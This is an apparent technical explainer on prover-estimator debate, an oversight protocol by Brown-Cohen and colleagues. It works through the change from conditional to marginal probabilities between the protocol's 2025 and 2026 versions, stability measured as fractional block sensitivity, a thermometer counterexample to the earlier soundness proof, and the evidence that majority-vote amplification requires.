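Completeness is the guarantee for honest provers. In the 2026 version, it applies when every split Alice makes is ρ-stable and a single strategy available to her answers every subclaim correctly, a condition called A-provability. She can then earn at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> on average, whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has.

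Her strategy is to call Bob's probability too low if the claim is true and too high if it is false. After each split, she picks the subclaim whose marginal probability is furthest from the truth.

Let *e*<sub>*k*</sub> be the error in *p*<sub>*k*</sub>, the probability Bob gave to the claim debated in round *k*. For a true claim *p*<sub>*k*</sub> is 1 − *e*<sub>*k*</sub>, and for a false one it is *e*<sub>*k*</sub>. Alice's average rewards are then as follows, with *r* = 1/ρ as before:

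- the opening: *r*<sup>*d*+1</sup> × (1 − *e*<sub>*d*</sub>)
- round *k*: at least *r*<sup>*k*</sup> × (*e*<sub>*k*</sub> − ρ*e*<sub>*k*−1</sub>)
- the judge's check: *e*<sub>0</sub>

The middle line uses stability. Suppose the claim in round *k* is true. Alice picks the subclaim on which Bob is most wrong, so his error on every other subclaim is at most *e*<sub>*k*−1</sub>. Stability then implies that the conclusion comes out false with probability at most ρ*e*<sub>*k*−1</sub>, so the average of *M* is at least 1 − ρ*e*<sub>*k*−1</sub>. Subtracting *p*<sub>*k*</sub> leaves at least *e*<sub>*k*</sub> − ρ*e*<sub>*k*−1</sub>. If the claim is false, the same argument works with the signs reversed.

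Because *r* is 1/ρ, *r*<sup>*k*</sup> × ρ is just *r*<sup>*k*−1</sup>. What Alice may lose in one round is therefore exactly what she gains back in the next. With three rounds, the rewards after the opening add up to at least

(*r*<sup>3</sup>*e*<sub>3</sub> − *r*<sup>2</sup>*e*<sub>2</sub>) + (*r*<sup>2</sup>*e*<sub>2</sub> − *r* *e*<sub>1</sub>) + (*r* *e*<sub>1</sub> − *e*<sub>0</sub>) + *e*<sub>0</sub> = *r*<sup>3</sup>*e*<sub>3</sub>.

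For *d* rounds the sum is *r*<sup>*d*</sup>*e*<sub>*d*</sub>, and adding the opening reward gives

*r*<sup>*d*+1</sup> + (*r*<sup>*d*</sup> − *r*<sup>*d*+1</sup>) × *e*<sub>*d*</sub>.

The second term can't be negative, since *r* is at most 1. Alice's total is therefore at least *r*<sup>*d*+1</sup>, which is 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup>. The sum printed in the 2026 version has two mistakes in its last step. Bob's error before the judge appears as a gain to him, but it is a loss. It also has the index of a further level, but it is his error on the subclaim that Alice has just picked. With both corrected, the terms cancel as above.

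If an argument is stable and Bob stays consistent, his error can shrink by at most a factor of ρ each round, while the stakes grow by the same factor. For example, with ρ = 2 and three rounds, the stakes are 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, then 1 for the judge's check. Suppose Bob denies a true claim outright, an error of 1. If he then reduces his error as fast as consistency allows, his errors on the subclaims Alice picks are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.

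He loses the same amount no matter when he gives up. If he admits the truth about the subclaims in the first round, he contradicts an error of 1 at a stake of 1/8. In the second round, the error is 1/2 at a stake of 1/4, and in the third it is 1/4 at a stake of 1/2. If he holds out until the judge's check, the error is 1/8 at a stake of 1. In each case, Alice earns the error times the stake, which is 1/8, twice the 1/16 she gets if he is honest from the start.

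The minimum is an average over the protocol's random draws, so Alice can still fall below it in a single debate. The guarantee also applies only to questions that meet both conditions. If stability fails on at most a share γ of the questions and A-provability fails on at most a share γ, the guarantee covers at least a share 1 − 2γ. Alice needs A-provability to play her strategy because she can't tell which of Bob's probabilities is furthest from the truth without knowing the right answers.

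### Stability as a linear programme

Finding ρ for a particular argument requires finding Bob's most efficient lie. Brown-Cohen and colleagues observe that the smallest ρ for which a split is stable equals its fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from the study of functions with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output. Kulkarni and Tal (2013), in *On Fractional Block Sensitivity*, credit this quantity to Tal and, independently, to Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan.

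The definition starts from overturning sets. An overturning set is a set of subclaims whose answers, if all reversed together, reverse the conclusion. Give each overturning set *B* a weight *w*<sub>*B*</sub> of zero or more. The fractional block sensitivity is the solution of this problem:

- make the total of all the weights *w*<sub>*B*</sub> as large as possible,
- while keeping the total weight of the sets that contain any given subclaim at 1 or less.

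This is a linear programme because the total and the limits are both sums of the weights, and standard software solves small problems of this kind quickly. With three true subclaims and a majority rule, the overturning sets are the three pairs and the set of all three. Each subclaim belongs to two pairs, so if each pair gets a weight of 1/2, each subclaim carries a weight of exactly 1. The total is 1.5, and no other choice of weights gives a higher total.

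Bob's lie has the same structure. Each pattern of answers he might name is wrong on some set of subclaims, and the probability he gives the pattern acts as the weight of that set. His error on one subclaim is the total probability of the patterns that are wrong on it, and his error on the conclusion is the total probability of the patterns whose mistakes form an overturning set.

If Bob's error on each subclaim is at most ε, the same linear programme, with ε in place of 1, gives the largest error he can cause in the conclusion. All the weights shrink in proportion, so this error is ε times the fractional block sensitivity ρ, up to a maximum of 1, where he denies the conclusion outright. The smallest error per subclaim that allows this is therefore 1/ρ. For the three subclaims it is 2/3. Bob says that one pair is false, with each pair equally likely, so each subclaim is false in two cases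 out of three.

Finding one efficient lie shows that ρ is at least a certain size, but doesn't rule out a better lie. *On Block Sensitivity and Fractional Block Sensitivity* (Ambainis, Prūsis and Vihrovs, 2018) describes a companion problem that gives an upper limit. It puts the weights on the subclaims and makes their total as small as possible, while requiring every overturning set to have a total weight of at least 1. The two problems always have the same optimal value. With three subclaims, a weight of 1/2 on each gives any two of them a total of 1. The three weights add up to 1.5, so no lie can magnify errors by more than a factor of 1.5.

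A checker can also use the second set of weights to decide which subclaim to check. Suppose a full list of answers leads to the wrong conclusion, and the checker picks one subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight. The wrong answers form an overturning set, so their total weight is at least 1 out of ρ. The checker therefore picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ, which is also Bob's chance of catching a lie in each round of Li and colleagues' protocol.

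According to Kulkarni and Tal, fractional block sensitivity is, up to a constant factor, the average number of answers that a randomised checker has to read. The checker must always accept the true list, and must have at least a 50% chance of rejecting any list that leads to a different conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues similarly interpret stability as a limit on how much of the debate tree anyone has to search. If small errors can't change the outcome by much, nobody needs to look at all *q*<sup>*d*</sup> questions at the bottom of the tree.

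### Two quick estimates

One can bound ρ from above and below without solving for it. ρ is at least the number of non-overlapping overturning sets one can find, because each of them can have a weight of 1. It is at most the size of the smallest group of subclaims whose answers settle the conclusion by themselves, because every overturning set must include at least one member of that group. For example, when ten subclaims must all be true, each one is an overturning set, and settling the conclusion takes all ten. Both bounds are 10, so ρ is 10.

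The limits can also be far apart. With nine true subclaims and a majority rule, any two groups of five overlap, so the lower limit is 1. Five true answers are enough to decide the main claim, so the upper limit is 5. The true value is 1.8.

Ambainis and colleagues study how misleading the lower limit can be. They build a family of rules from networks in which one point is connected to all the others. A simpler example in the same spirit is a party of ten guests, none of whom have met. Alice claims that no guest has met all the others, and supports this with 45 subclaims, one for each pair of guests, that the two have never met. Her conclusion is false only if all nine subclaims about some guest are wrong. The sets of nine for any two guests share the subclaim about that pair, so the lower limit is 1.

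But Bob can say that one guest, chosen at random, has met everyone. Each subclaim is then wrong for two of the ten possible guests, an error of 0.2, and ρ is 5. Counting only the separate ways in which the argument could fail would give one, which underestimates its fragility by a factor of five. In the worst case over all possible answers, the fractional measure for the family of rules in the 2018 paper grows as the lower limit to the power 3/2. Ambainis and colleagues note that it can never exceed the square of the lower limit.

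All *q* answers together always settle the conclusion, so ρ is never greater than *q*. Setting ρ = *q* in the protocol would therefore admit every split, however fragile, but with ten subclaims and three rounds, the honest prover's minimum would be 1/10,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this with ordinary recursive debate in which Bob picks subclaims at random and finds a single flaw about once in *q*<sup>*d*</sup> attempts. Their protocol improves on that only if ρ is well below *q*.

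### Values for simple rules

The same method gives ρ for the simplest rules. The last column is Bob's smallest possible error per subclaim if he denies the conclusion outright.

| The rule needs | True answers | ρ | Error needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All *q* subclaims | All true | *q* | 1/*q* |
| Any one subclaim | At least one true | 1 | 1 |
| A majority, with *q* odd | All true | 2*q*/(*q* + 1) | (*q* + 1)/(2*q*) |
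| A majority | Two thirds true | 4 | 1/4 |
| A majority | A share *a* true | *a*/(*a* − 1/2) | 1 − 1/(2*a*) |

The last two rows are exact when *q* is even and a tie overturns the conclusion, and are slightly too high otherwise. To reach a tie, Bob must reverse (*a* − 1/2)*q* of the *aq* true subclaims. His best strategy is to spread the reversals evenly, which gives an error of (*a* − 1/2)/*a* on each. Kulkarni and Tal use the same even spreading in their proofs about rules that treat all their inputs alike.

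With a majority rule, an argument's stability depends heavily on the margin, so having many subclaims doesn't make it stable if nearly half of them are false. If 90 of 100 subclaims are true, ρ is 2.25. It rises to 3 with 75 true subclaims, 6 with 60, and 51 with 51. In the last case, a single error produces a tie, so the argument is as fragile as one in which 51 subclaims must all hold.

The same rule can also have very different constants for yes and no. Suppose the answer is yes only if all ten subclaims are true. When they are all true, ρ is 10. When at least one is false, the honest answer is no, and Bob can overturn it only by claiming that every false subclaim is true, which makes him completely wrong about each of them, so ρ is 1. An honest prover who answers no therefore has a very stable argument, but she also has to know which subclaims are false. Nobody knows this in the factoring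 example, so her argument would be stable but not A-provable.

The rule that needs only one subclaim to be true has the opposite pattern, with ρ = 1 if at least one subclaim is true and ρ = *q* if all are false, because any single error would then change the answer. Kulkarni and Tal prove that some fragility is unavoidable for any rule that doesn't always give the same answer and in which each subclaim could trade places with any other, perhaps with some further reshuffling, without changing how the rule works. For any such rule, some pattern of true answers makes ρ at least the square root of *q*. With 100 subclaims that is 10, so no such rule is very stable for every set of answers.

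The constants multiply over several rounds. If Alice splits each claim into ten necessary subclaims for three rounds, the factor is 10<sup>3</sup>, and Bob needs an error of only 0.001 in the final subclaims. If each split instead has nine true subclaims and a majority rule, the factor is 1.8<sup>3</sup>, or about 5.8, and he needs an error of about 0.17.

None of these constants is below 1. If the subclaims matter at all, none can be, because at least one overturning set must exist, and giving it a weight of 1 brings the total to 1. Bob can always use such a set to put all his doubt on a single outcome. With nine true subclaims, for example, he can say that all are true with probability 0.9 and all are false with probability 0.1. Each subclaim then has probability 0.9, and so does the conclusion. The same would hold with nine hundred subclaims. The 2025 version, which measured errors in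 conditional probabilities, nevertheless required a ρ below 1.

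## Why was the definition of stability changed in 2026?

A ρ below 1 made sense in the 2025 version because Bob gave conditional probabilities. He went through the subclaims in order, and after he gave each probability, the protocol used it to draw a true or false answer. He then gave the probability of the next subclaim given the answers drawn so far. When Alice picked a subclaim, the next round started from the conditional probability Bob had given it. In the 2026 version, the next round starts from the marginal probability.

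### The 2025 definition

The 2025 definition uses two numbers, an error size ε below 1/2 and a constant ρ between 0 and 1. Suppose each of Bob's conditional probabilities is less than ε from the truth, whatever answers came before it. The split is (ε, ρ)-stable if the probability of the conclusion then shifts by less than ρε. The main theorem used ρ = 1/2, so errors had to shrink by at least half at each step up the tree.

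This limit on conditional probabilities prevents Bob from grouping his errors. Suppose Alice has three true subclaims and a majority rule, and ε is 0.1. Even if the first answer drawn is wrong, Bob can give the second at most a 0.1 probability of being wrong. The worst he can do is make each answer wrong independently with probability 0.1. At least two answers are then wrong with probability 3 × 0.1<sup>2</sup> × 0.9 + 0.1<sup>3</sup> = 0.028, well below the limit of 0.05 for ρ = 1/2.

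The 2026 definition limits only the marginal probabilities, so Bob can decide which errors occur together. He can say there is a 0.15 probability that exactly two subclaims are false, with each pair equally likely. Each subclaim is then false with probability 0.1, as before, but the conclusion is false with probability 0.15.

The table shows how far Bob can shift the conclusion under each definition if his error on each subclaim is at most 0.1. All the subclaims are true.

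| The rule needs | 2025 definition | 2026 definition |
|---|---|---|
| A majority of three | 0.028 | 0.15 |
| A majority of nine | 0.0009 | 0.18 |
| All ten | 0.65 | 1 |

Going from three subclaims to nine makes the majority argument about thirty times safer under the 2025 definition but slightly less safe under the 2026 one. For the split in the last row, the 2025 theorem gives an honest prover no guarantee, because no ρ below 1 fits it. The 2026 theorem covers this split if the protocol sets ρ to 10, but the guaranteed reward is then small.

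### What the authors say about the error

In a footnote to the 2026 version, Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that the earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem, which came from its definition of stability. The corrected definition limits changes in marginal probabilities, whereas "the original mistaken definition used conditional probabilities". They credit Lijie Chen of the University of California, Berkeley, and Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun of the University of Texas at Austin with finding and fixing the error. All three were added as authors in the 2026 version.

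The footnote doesn't include an example or specify which half of the theorem failed. The 2025 rules imply that soundness fails, because they let a prover earn reward from a subclaim she knows nothing about. The example below is a reconstruction, and Chen, Li and Xun may have found the error another way.

### Two readings from one thermometer

Someone took one temperature reading in the morning and one in the evening with the same thermometer. Both readings are accurate if the thermometer was working and wrong if it was broken. The two cases are equally likely, and neither debater can tell which is true. The judge can find out by checking a maintenance log.

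Alice claims that exactly one of the readings is accurate. Both debaters know this is false. She offers two subclaims, that the morning reading is accurate and that the evening reading is accurate. The agreed rule counts her claim as true if exactly one subclaim is true. There is one round before the judge's check.

Bob gives the claim a probability of 0 and the morning reading a probability of 1/2. Suppose the protocol draws "false" for the morning reading. That answer implies the thermometer was broken, so Bob must give the evening reading a probability of 0. Both drawn answers are then false, so the conclusion is false. Bob has been consistent, and every probability he gave was the best available.

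Alice now picks the evening reading. Under the 2025 rules its probability is 0, and she calls this too low. She gains 1 if the log shows that the thermometer was working and 0 otherwise, so her average gain is 1/2. If the protocol had drawn "true" for the morning reading, Bob would have had to give the evening reading a probability of 1, and she could have called that too high for the same average gain. In both cases, she only has to bet against the answer the protocol drew.

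Carrying forward the marginal probability removes this gain. The evening reading is accurate in half of all cases, so its marginal probability is 1/2 whatever the protocol drew for the morning. If Alice claims that 1/2 is too low, she is equally likely to gain or lose 1/2.

Under the 2025 rules, Bob could try to protect himself by pretending the readings are unrelated, but this puts him at a disadvantage elsewhere. The table gives Alice's average reward for three replies. As before, *r* is the ratio between the stakes of successive stages.

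| Bob's reply under the 2025 rules | Opening | Consistency check | Judge's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the claim 0, and links the readings | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Gives the claim 0, and treats the readings as independent | 0 | *r*/2 | 0 |
| Gives the claim 1/2, and treats the readings as independent | *r*<sup>2</sup>/2 | 0 | 0 |

If the readings were independent, exactly one would be accurate half the time. In the second row, this contradicts the probability of 0 that Bob gave the claim. In the third row, Bob avoids the contradiction by giving the claim a probability of 1/2, but then the opening draw matches Alice's false answer half the time.

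The third reply gives Alice the least, and Bob can't do better if she plays well. She calls his probability for the claim too low when it is below 1/2 and about right otherwise, then bets against whatever he says about the evening reading. This earns her at least *r*<sup>2</sup>/2 on average from a claim that is always false. According to the soundness theorem, a prover who is never right should earn less than η, which can be as small as one likes. The honest prover's guaranteed minimum in this debate was (1 − ε) × *r*<sup>2</sup>, so Alice can get slightly more than half of that by lying every time.

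### The step that fails in the proof

The soundness proof relies on Bob's probabilities passing tests that compare a complete list of true answers with a complete list of answers drawn from his distribution. In the thermometer example, Bob's linked reply passes every such test because, in each list, the two readings are both accurate half the time and both wrong the other half.

The 2025 rules, however, reward Alice according to a mixture of the two lists. The protocol draws the morning answer from Bob's distribution and uses it to determine his probability for the evening. The judge then gives the true evening answer. In this mixed list the readings disagree half the time, which never happens in either complete list. The 2025 proof rewrites Alice's reward as a difference between averages over the two complete lists, so it leaves out the reward she can get from the mixture.

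Bob's conditional probability would be fair if the earlier answers were true, but the protocol can't ensure that without settling every earlier subclaim, which recursive debate is supposed to avoid. A marginal probability doesn't depend on the earlier answers, so carrying it forward instead repairs this step. This also stops the order in which Alice lists her subclaims from affecting the probability she can challenge. In the thermometer example, the 2025 rules gave the evening reading a probability of 0 or 1 because it came second, and would have given it 1/2 if it had come first.

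### What an honest prover loses

The conditional probabilities also let an honest prover penalize invented connections between subclaims. In the earlier example of three true subclaims with a majority rule, Bob gives each of the three pairs a 0.05 probability of being false, for a total of 0.15, and says that otherwise all three subclaims are true.

Suppose the protocol draws "false" for the first subclaim and "true" for the second. In Bob's story errors come only in pairs, so he has to say that the third is certainly false. It is in fact true, and under the 2025 rules Alice could challenge that probability of 0 and gain 1 from the judge. Her best challenge depends on what the protocol draws:

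- All three true (probability 0.85): she gains 0.1 by challenging the first subclaim.
- Only the first two false (0.05): she gains 0.5 by challenging the second.
- Only the first and third false (0.05): she gains 1 by challenging the third.
- Only the last two false (0.05): she gains 1 by challenging the third.

Her average gain is 0.21. Under the 2026 rules, each subclaim has a marginal probability of 0.9, so she gains only 0.1 whichever she picks.

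Bob's link between the answers was correct in the thermometer example but invented in this one. The 2025 rules rewarded Alice for challenging the link in both cases, while the 2026 rules don't reward her in either. An honest argument therefore has to hold up even when Bob invents links between its parts, so the new definition covers every joint distribution with small marginal errors.

Using marginal probabilities also means that the definition can't require errors to shrink from level to level. Brown-Cohen and Irving explained stability in 2025 by saying that if Bob believes each subclaim with 90 per cent probability, he should believe the main claim with, say, 95 per cent. That doesn't follow with marginal probabilities, because Bob can group all his errors together, as in the earlier example with nine subclaims, and leave the main claim at 90 per cent.

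The original completeness proof required Bob's errors to shrink between the subclaims and the conclusion drawn from them. Its honest prover ignored any error of ε or less. Her gain came from the last round, *k*, in which Bob's probability for the claim was off by more than ε. His errors on that round's subclaims were at most ε, so stability kept his error on the conclusion to at most ρε. She therefore gained at least *r*<sup>*k*</sup> × (ε − ρε). Her losses in all earlier rounds totalled less than 2*r*<sup>*k*+1</sup>, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues set *r* to ε(1 − ρ)/4 to keep these losses to at most half of the gain.

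If ρ is 1 or more, the guaranteed gain and the value the formula gives for *r* are both zero or negative. The 2026 proof therefore counts errors of every size and relies on the cancellation between rounds described earlier.

### What changed in the theorem

The table compares the two versions of the theorem. The sizes of Bob's circuit leave out constant factors, and *n* is the length of the question in bits.

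| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Probability carried to the next round | Conditional | Marginal |
| Stability constant | ρ below 1, for one chosen ε | ρ of 1 or more, for every ε |
| Reward ratio *r* | ε(1 − ρ)/4 | 1/ρ |
| Honest prover's minimum | (1 − ε) × *r*<sup>*d*+1</sup> | 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> |
| Size of Bob's circuit | *q* 2<sup>2*q*</sup> *n* *d*<sup>2</sup>/η<sup>2</sup> | *q* 2<sup>3*q*</sup> *n* *d*<sup>2</sup>/η<sup>2</sup> |
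| Theorem that stable arguments exist | Yes, given enough independent evidence | None |

Written in terms of *r*, the soundness limit on a dishonest prover's reward is the same in both versions.

For a tree of the same depth, the corrected rules can guarantee an honest prover, Alice, a much larger reward. With ε = 0.1 and ρ = 1/2, the 2025 formula gives *r* = 1/80, so her minimum reward over three rounds is 0.9/80<sup>4</sup>, or about one in 45 million. Under the 2026 rules, if each split has nine true subclaims and a majority rule, the constant is 1.8 and her minimum is 1/1.8<sup>4</sup>, or about 0.095. The 2025 stakes had to rise steeply because one late gain had to outweigh all her possible earlier losses. Since ε is below 1/2 and ρ is above 0, they always rose by a factor of more than 8 per round.

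The 2025 theorem partly made up for this by using wide, shallow trees, with the depth set so that the honest prover's minimum reward was (1 − ε)/*n*, even when the full written argument had length *n*<sup>*c*</sup> for some larger power *c*. The 2026 version states the minimum directly in terms of ρ and *d*, so the reward depends on how stable an argument Alice can find.

In the 2026 version, Bob's circuit grows by an extra factor of 2<sup>*q*</sup>, where *q* is the number of subclaims. This factor is 1,024 for ten subclaims and about a million for twenty, so splitting a claim into many subclaims now takes Bob more computation.

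The error also affected a second theorem in the 2025 version. According to this theorem, Alice would answer more than a fraction 1 − 4ε of the questions correctly in any approximate Stackelberg equilibrium, provided that stability and A-provability almost always held. The proof uses the soundness result to show that lying would lower her reward, so the proof fails along with that result.

The 2026 version also drops the section on the existence of stable arguments. That section used majority votes over independent evidence to build splits with ρ = 1/2, a value no split can achieve under the new definition. Its proof assumed that independent errors were the worst Bob could do to a majority vote. This is true when every conditional error is small, but not when only the marginal errors are small.

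## When do several lines of support make an argument stable?

In an obfuscated argument, such as the one about factoring, one false subclaim is hidden among many true ones. This works only if one false subclaim is enough to overturn the conclusion. Suppose Alice offers nine subclaims and the agreed rule requires a majority of them to be true. If her conclusion is false, at least five of the subclaims are false. Someone who picks a subclaim at random will then get a false one more than half the time, even without knowing anything about the subject.

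If Alice also defends each false subclaim with nine smaller ones under the same rule, at least five of those are false too. After three splits, the tree has 729 questions at the bottom, and at least 125 of Alice's answers must be wrong. If every split instead has ten subclaims that must all be true, a single wrong answer out of 1,000 can support a false conclusion.

### Finding a false subclaim at random

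A checker can pick each subclaim with equal probability when a rule treats them all alike, but other rules call for unequal probabilities. Suppose Alice argues that regulators should approve a drug. Her conclusion needs one subclaim about safety to be true, as well as at least two of three other subclaims, each of which is that a trial found a benefit. She says all four are true.

If she is wrong, either the safety subclaim is false or at least two of the trial subclaims are. A checker who picks one of the four subclaims with equal probability finds a false safety subclaim only 25 per cent of the time. Picking safety with probability 0.4 and each trial with probability 0.2 gives the checker at least a 40 per cent chance of finding a false subclaim in either case.

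These odds come from the second linear programme described earlier, which puts weights on the subclaims. The best weights are 1 for safety and 1/2 for each trial. They add up to 2.5, which is ρ, and dividing each weight by ρ gives the odds.

No other odds guarantee the checker a better chance than this. Suppose that safety is the only false subclaim with probability 0.4, and that each pair of trials is false with probability 0.2. Each of the four subclaims is then false with probability 0.4, so the checker has a 40 per cent chance of finding a false one whichever they pick. Bob would give these same probabilities to deny a true conclusion with the smallest possible errors. The constant ρ therefore measures both how small Bob's errors can be when he denies a true conclusion and how hard it is to catch Alice defending a false one.

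*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) calls the lower estimate of ρ described earlier the packing number and the upper estimate the hitting number. For the drug argument, these are 2 and 3. If the weights can be fractions, the two numbers are equal, and for the drug argument both are 2.5.

Kulkarni and Tal add that the equality holds for every list of answers, not only the worst one. The checker can therefore work out the odds from the list Alice gives, without knowing the true answers. About ρ independent picks from one list miss every false subclaim at most 37 per cent of the time.

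A version of this also applies to conclusions that are a matter of degree. In *Oracle Separations for the Quantum-Classical Polynomial Hierarchy* (2024), the weights of a set of answers must add up to at least the amount by which reversing those answers would change the result. If reversing two answers would lower a score from 0.9 to 0.6, their weights only have to add up to 0.3.

The checker can repeat the procedure down the tree, as Bob does in Li and colleagues' protocol. Each time the checker picks a subclaim, Alice must defend that subclaim with a new list. After *d* splits, the probability that the checker has reached an error the judge can see is at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*</sup>.

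If each of three splits takes a majority of nine subclaims, one random descent reaches an error with probability (5/9)<sup>3</sup>, or about 0.17, and sixteen separate descents find an error 95 per cent of the time. If each split has ten necessary subclaims, the probability is 0.001, and reaching 95 per cent takes about 3,000 descents. That tree has only 1,000 questions at the bottom, so the judge would do better to answer all of them. In prover-estimator debate, Alice chooses the path, and a low ρ instead protects an honest prover's reward.

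### Adding support by majority vote

Many arguments have no redundant support. The 2025 version of prover-estimator debate included a method for adding it, based on an idea John von Neumann published in 1956. He proposed building reliable circuits from unreliable components by running several copies of a component and taking the majority output. In debate, the unreliable components are human judgements.

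Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare an ideal judge, who is always right, with a judge drawn at random, who sometimes errs. A problem is *s*-supported if every judgement needed to check a proof has *s* other questions that can replace it. The random judge's answer to each of these questions must agree with the ideal judge's answer to the original question with probability at least 1 − ε/(4*n*), where *n* is the length of the whole problem in bits and ε is the size of error that the argument has to withstand. With ε = 0.1 and a problem of 1,000 bits, the two answers may disagree at most once in 40,000 times for each replacement question.

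This probability has to hold even given the judge's answers to the other pieces of evidence. Nine laboratory reports don't meet the condition if they all rely on one instrument that may be faulty. Each report might be right 99.9975 per cent of the time, but if eight of them are wrong, the ninth almost certainly is too.

The strict figure of ε/(4*n*) was chosen for convenience. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that evidence that is right two thirds of the time would also work if Alice combined enough of it by majority vote. In the 1,000-bit problem, about 180 weak pieces could replace each strong one, according to the bound they use elsewhere for votes.

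An *s*-supported problem has stable arguments if *s* is large enough (Theorem 8.3 of the 2025 version). Suppose checking a full written proof takes *n*<sup>*c*</sup> steps. If *s* is at least of the order of *c*<sup>*d*</sup>, there is a tree of depth *d* = log *n*/log(8/ε) − 1 in which every split satisfies the old definition with ρ = 1/2. Stability can still fail, with probability at most ε/(4*n*), because the random judge occasionally gets too much wrong.

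### The proof, layer by layer

The proof begins with a circuit that checks the written argument. Its first layer checks single steps, and each gate in a higher layer combines *w* results from the layer below, all of which must be correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues then insert votes, working upwards:

1. They replace each original judgement with a majority vote over κ pieces of evidence.
2. They connect these votes to the gates of the first layer.
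3. They make κ copies of each gate, with fresh evidence for every copy, and take a majority vote over the copies.
4. They connect *w* of the new votes to each gate in the next layer, and repeat steps 3 and 4 up to the top.

In the debate, one split covers one gate together with all the votes that feed it, so it has *w*κ subclaims.

The votes must first preserve the right answer. Each piece of evidence is wrong with probability at most ε/(4*n*), and for large *n* a majority of more than three such pieces is wrong with probability at most ε/(4*nw*). A gate that depends on *w* votes is then wrong with probability at most *w* times that, or ε/(4*n*). This is the same bound we started with, so the same reasoning works for the next layer. Without the votes, the error bound would grow by a factor of *w* at every layer.

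Stability is the other requirement. Bob may shift each conditional probability by up to ε, so each support is wrong with probability at most 3ε/2, allowing for the evidence's own mistakes. The number of copies, κ, must be large enough that a vote among these supports fails with probability at most ε/(2*w*). The chance that any of the *w* votes fails is then at most ε/2, as ρ = 1/2 requires. With ε = 0.1 and ten votes per gate, the error is at most 0.15 for each support, 0.005 for each vote and 0.05 for the conclusion.

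This step needs ε to be below 1/3, although the theorem allows any value below 1/2. At ε = 1/3, the allowance of 3ε/2 reaches 1/2, and a vote no longer reduces the error.

### How much evidence this takes

The proof sets the number of copies at

κ = 3 ln(2*w*/ε) / *D*, where *D* = ½ ln(1/(4*p*(1 − *p*))) and *p* = 1 − 3ε/2.

*D* measures how far each support is from a coin flip. With ε = 0.1 and *w* = 10, *p* is 0.85 and *D* is about 0.34, so κ is about 47. The formula in the 2025 version omits the ½ and gives a κ of about 24. This error doesn't affect the theorem, because the factor of 3 is larger than stability requires.

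Every copy at every layer needs fresh evidence, so the amount required multiplies with each layer. In a tree of depth 3, each original judgement needs 47<sup>3</sup> pieces of evidence, which is more than 100,000. A proof with 1,000 judgements would need over 100 million. The judge still answers only one question per debate, but all of this evidence has to exist, and Alice has to know what each piece shows. Each split would also have 470 subclaims, which is far too many for an estimator whose circuit size grows exponentially with that number.

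Much of the total comes from loose bounds. An exact count of the possible votes shows that 11 copies are enough to reduce an error of 0.15 to below 0.005, so the total at depth 3 is only 11<sup>3</sup>, or 1,331. But the total still grows exponentially with depth, reaching about 1.8 million at depth 6.

The theorem also uses far more than ten votes per gate. It sets the number of votes, *w*, to the order of (8/ε)<sup>*c*</sup>. If checking the proof takes *n*<sup>2</sup> steps (so *c* = 2) and ε is 0.1, *w* is 6,400, ignoring constant factors. The formula then gives about 105 copies per vote, so at depth 3 each judgement needs more than a million pieces of evidence.

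The construction also changes the question under debate. Alice now argues that a long series of votes supports the original answer, rather than that the answer is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the judge must know the evidence is *s*-supported to trust that the two questions have the same answer. If it isn't, an honest debate about the votes could still give a wrong answer to the original question. Relying on voting therefore adds a safety assumption, whereas the stability requirement alone affects only usefulness.

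### When errors occur together

The 2025 construction works because the limit on conditional errors makes independent errors the worst case. The table extends the earlier comparison of majority votes to 47 supports, each wrong with probability 0.1. The last column gives the worst case when errors can occur together.

| Number of supports | Errors independent | Errors grouped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
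| 9 | 0.0009 | 0.18 |
| 47 | less than 2 in a trillion | 0.196 |

If each support is wrong with probability 0.1, nine supports produce 0.9 errors on average, however the errors are grouped. The majority is wrong only when at least five supports are wrong, which can happen at most 0.9/5 = 0.18 of the time. With 47 supports the limit is 4.7/24, or about 0.196. As the number of supports grows, the limit approaches 0.2, twice the error rate of a single support.

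Because the 2026 rules let Bob invent links between subclaims, the new definition uses this worst case even when the supports really are independent.

### What copying does under the 2026 definition

Neither version of the paper calculates what von Neumann's method does to ρ under the corrected definition, but the linear programme gives the answer. Take a chain of *w* links, all of which must hold, and support each link with a majority vote over κ true subclaims, where κ is odd. An overturning set needs more than half of the subclaims behind any one link. Each link therefore contributes 2κ/(κ + 1) to the total weight. The links have no subclaims in common, so

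ρ = 2*w*κ/(κ + 1).

A bare chain of *w* links has ρ = *w*. Giving each of ten links nine supports raises ρ from 10 to 18. In a one-round debate, the honest prover's guaranteed minimum of 1/ρ<sup>2</sup> then falls from 0.01 to about 0.003.

If a link rests on one subclaim, Bob has to call that subclaim false to deny the link, but if it rests on nine, he only has to call five of them false. If he picks the five at random, he is still right about each subclaim with probability 4/9. To deny that the whole chain holds with the least error on any one subclaim, he picks one of the ten links at random and then five of its nine subclaims at random. He then calls each subclaim false with probability 1/10 × 5/9 = 1/18.

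Taking the votes in a separate round doesn't help either. Kulkarni and Tal cite a result by Tal that when the output of one rule feeds into another, the constant for the combined rule is at least the product of the two separate constants. This holds when all the answers are true and each rule counts a full set of true answers as true. Multiplying the weights in the second linear programme shows that the constant can't exceed this product. Splitting an argument into ten necessary links, then each link into nine supports, therefore magnifies errors by 10 × 1.8 = 18, the same as before.

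Alice might instead copy the whole argument, giving several complete chains of *w* links, so that her conclusion holds if any one of them is intact. Bob has to break every chain, but breaking a chain takes only one false link. He can say that each chain has exactly one false link, equally likely to be any of its links, so his error on each link is 1/*w*. The constant is still *w*, however many chains she adds.

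The table compares ways of arranging the support for a ten-link argument in which every subclaim is true. The 2025 column shows how far Bob can shift the conclusion with conditional errors of 0.1.

| Arrangement | Subclaims | Largest shift, 2025 version | ρ, 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain, one support per link | 10 | 0.65 | 10 |
| One chain, a majority of nine supports per link | 90 | 0.009 | 18 |
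| One chain, any one of nine supports per link | 90 | 0.00000001 | 10 |
| Nine complete chains, any one enough | 90 | 0.02 | 10 |
| Nine complete chains, a majority needed | 90 | 0.83 | 18 |

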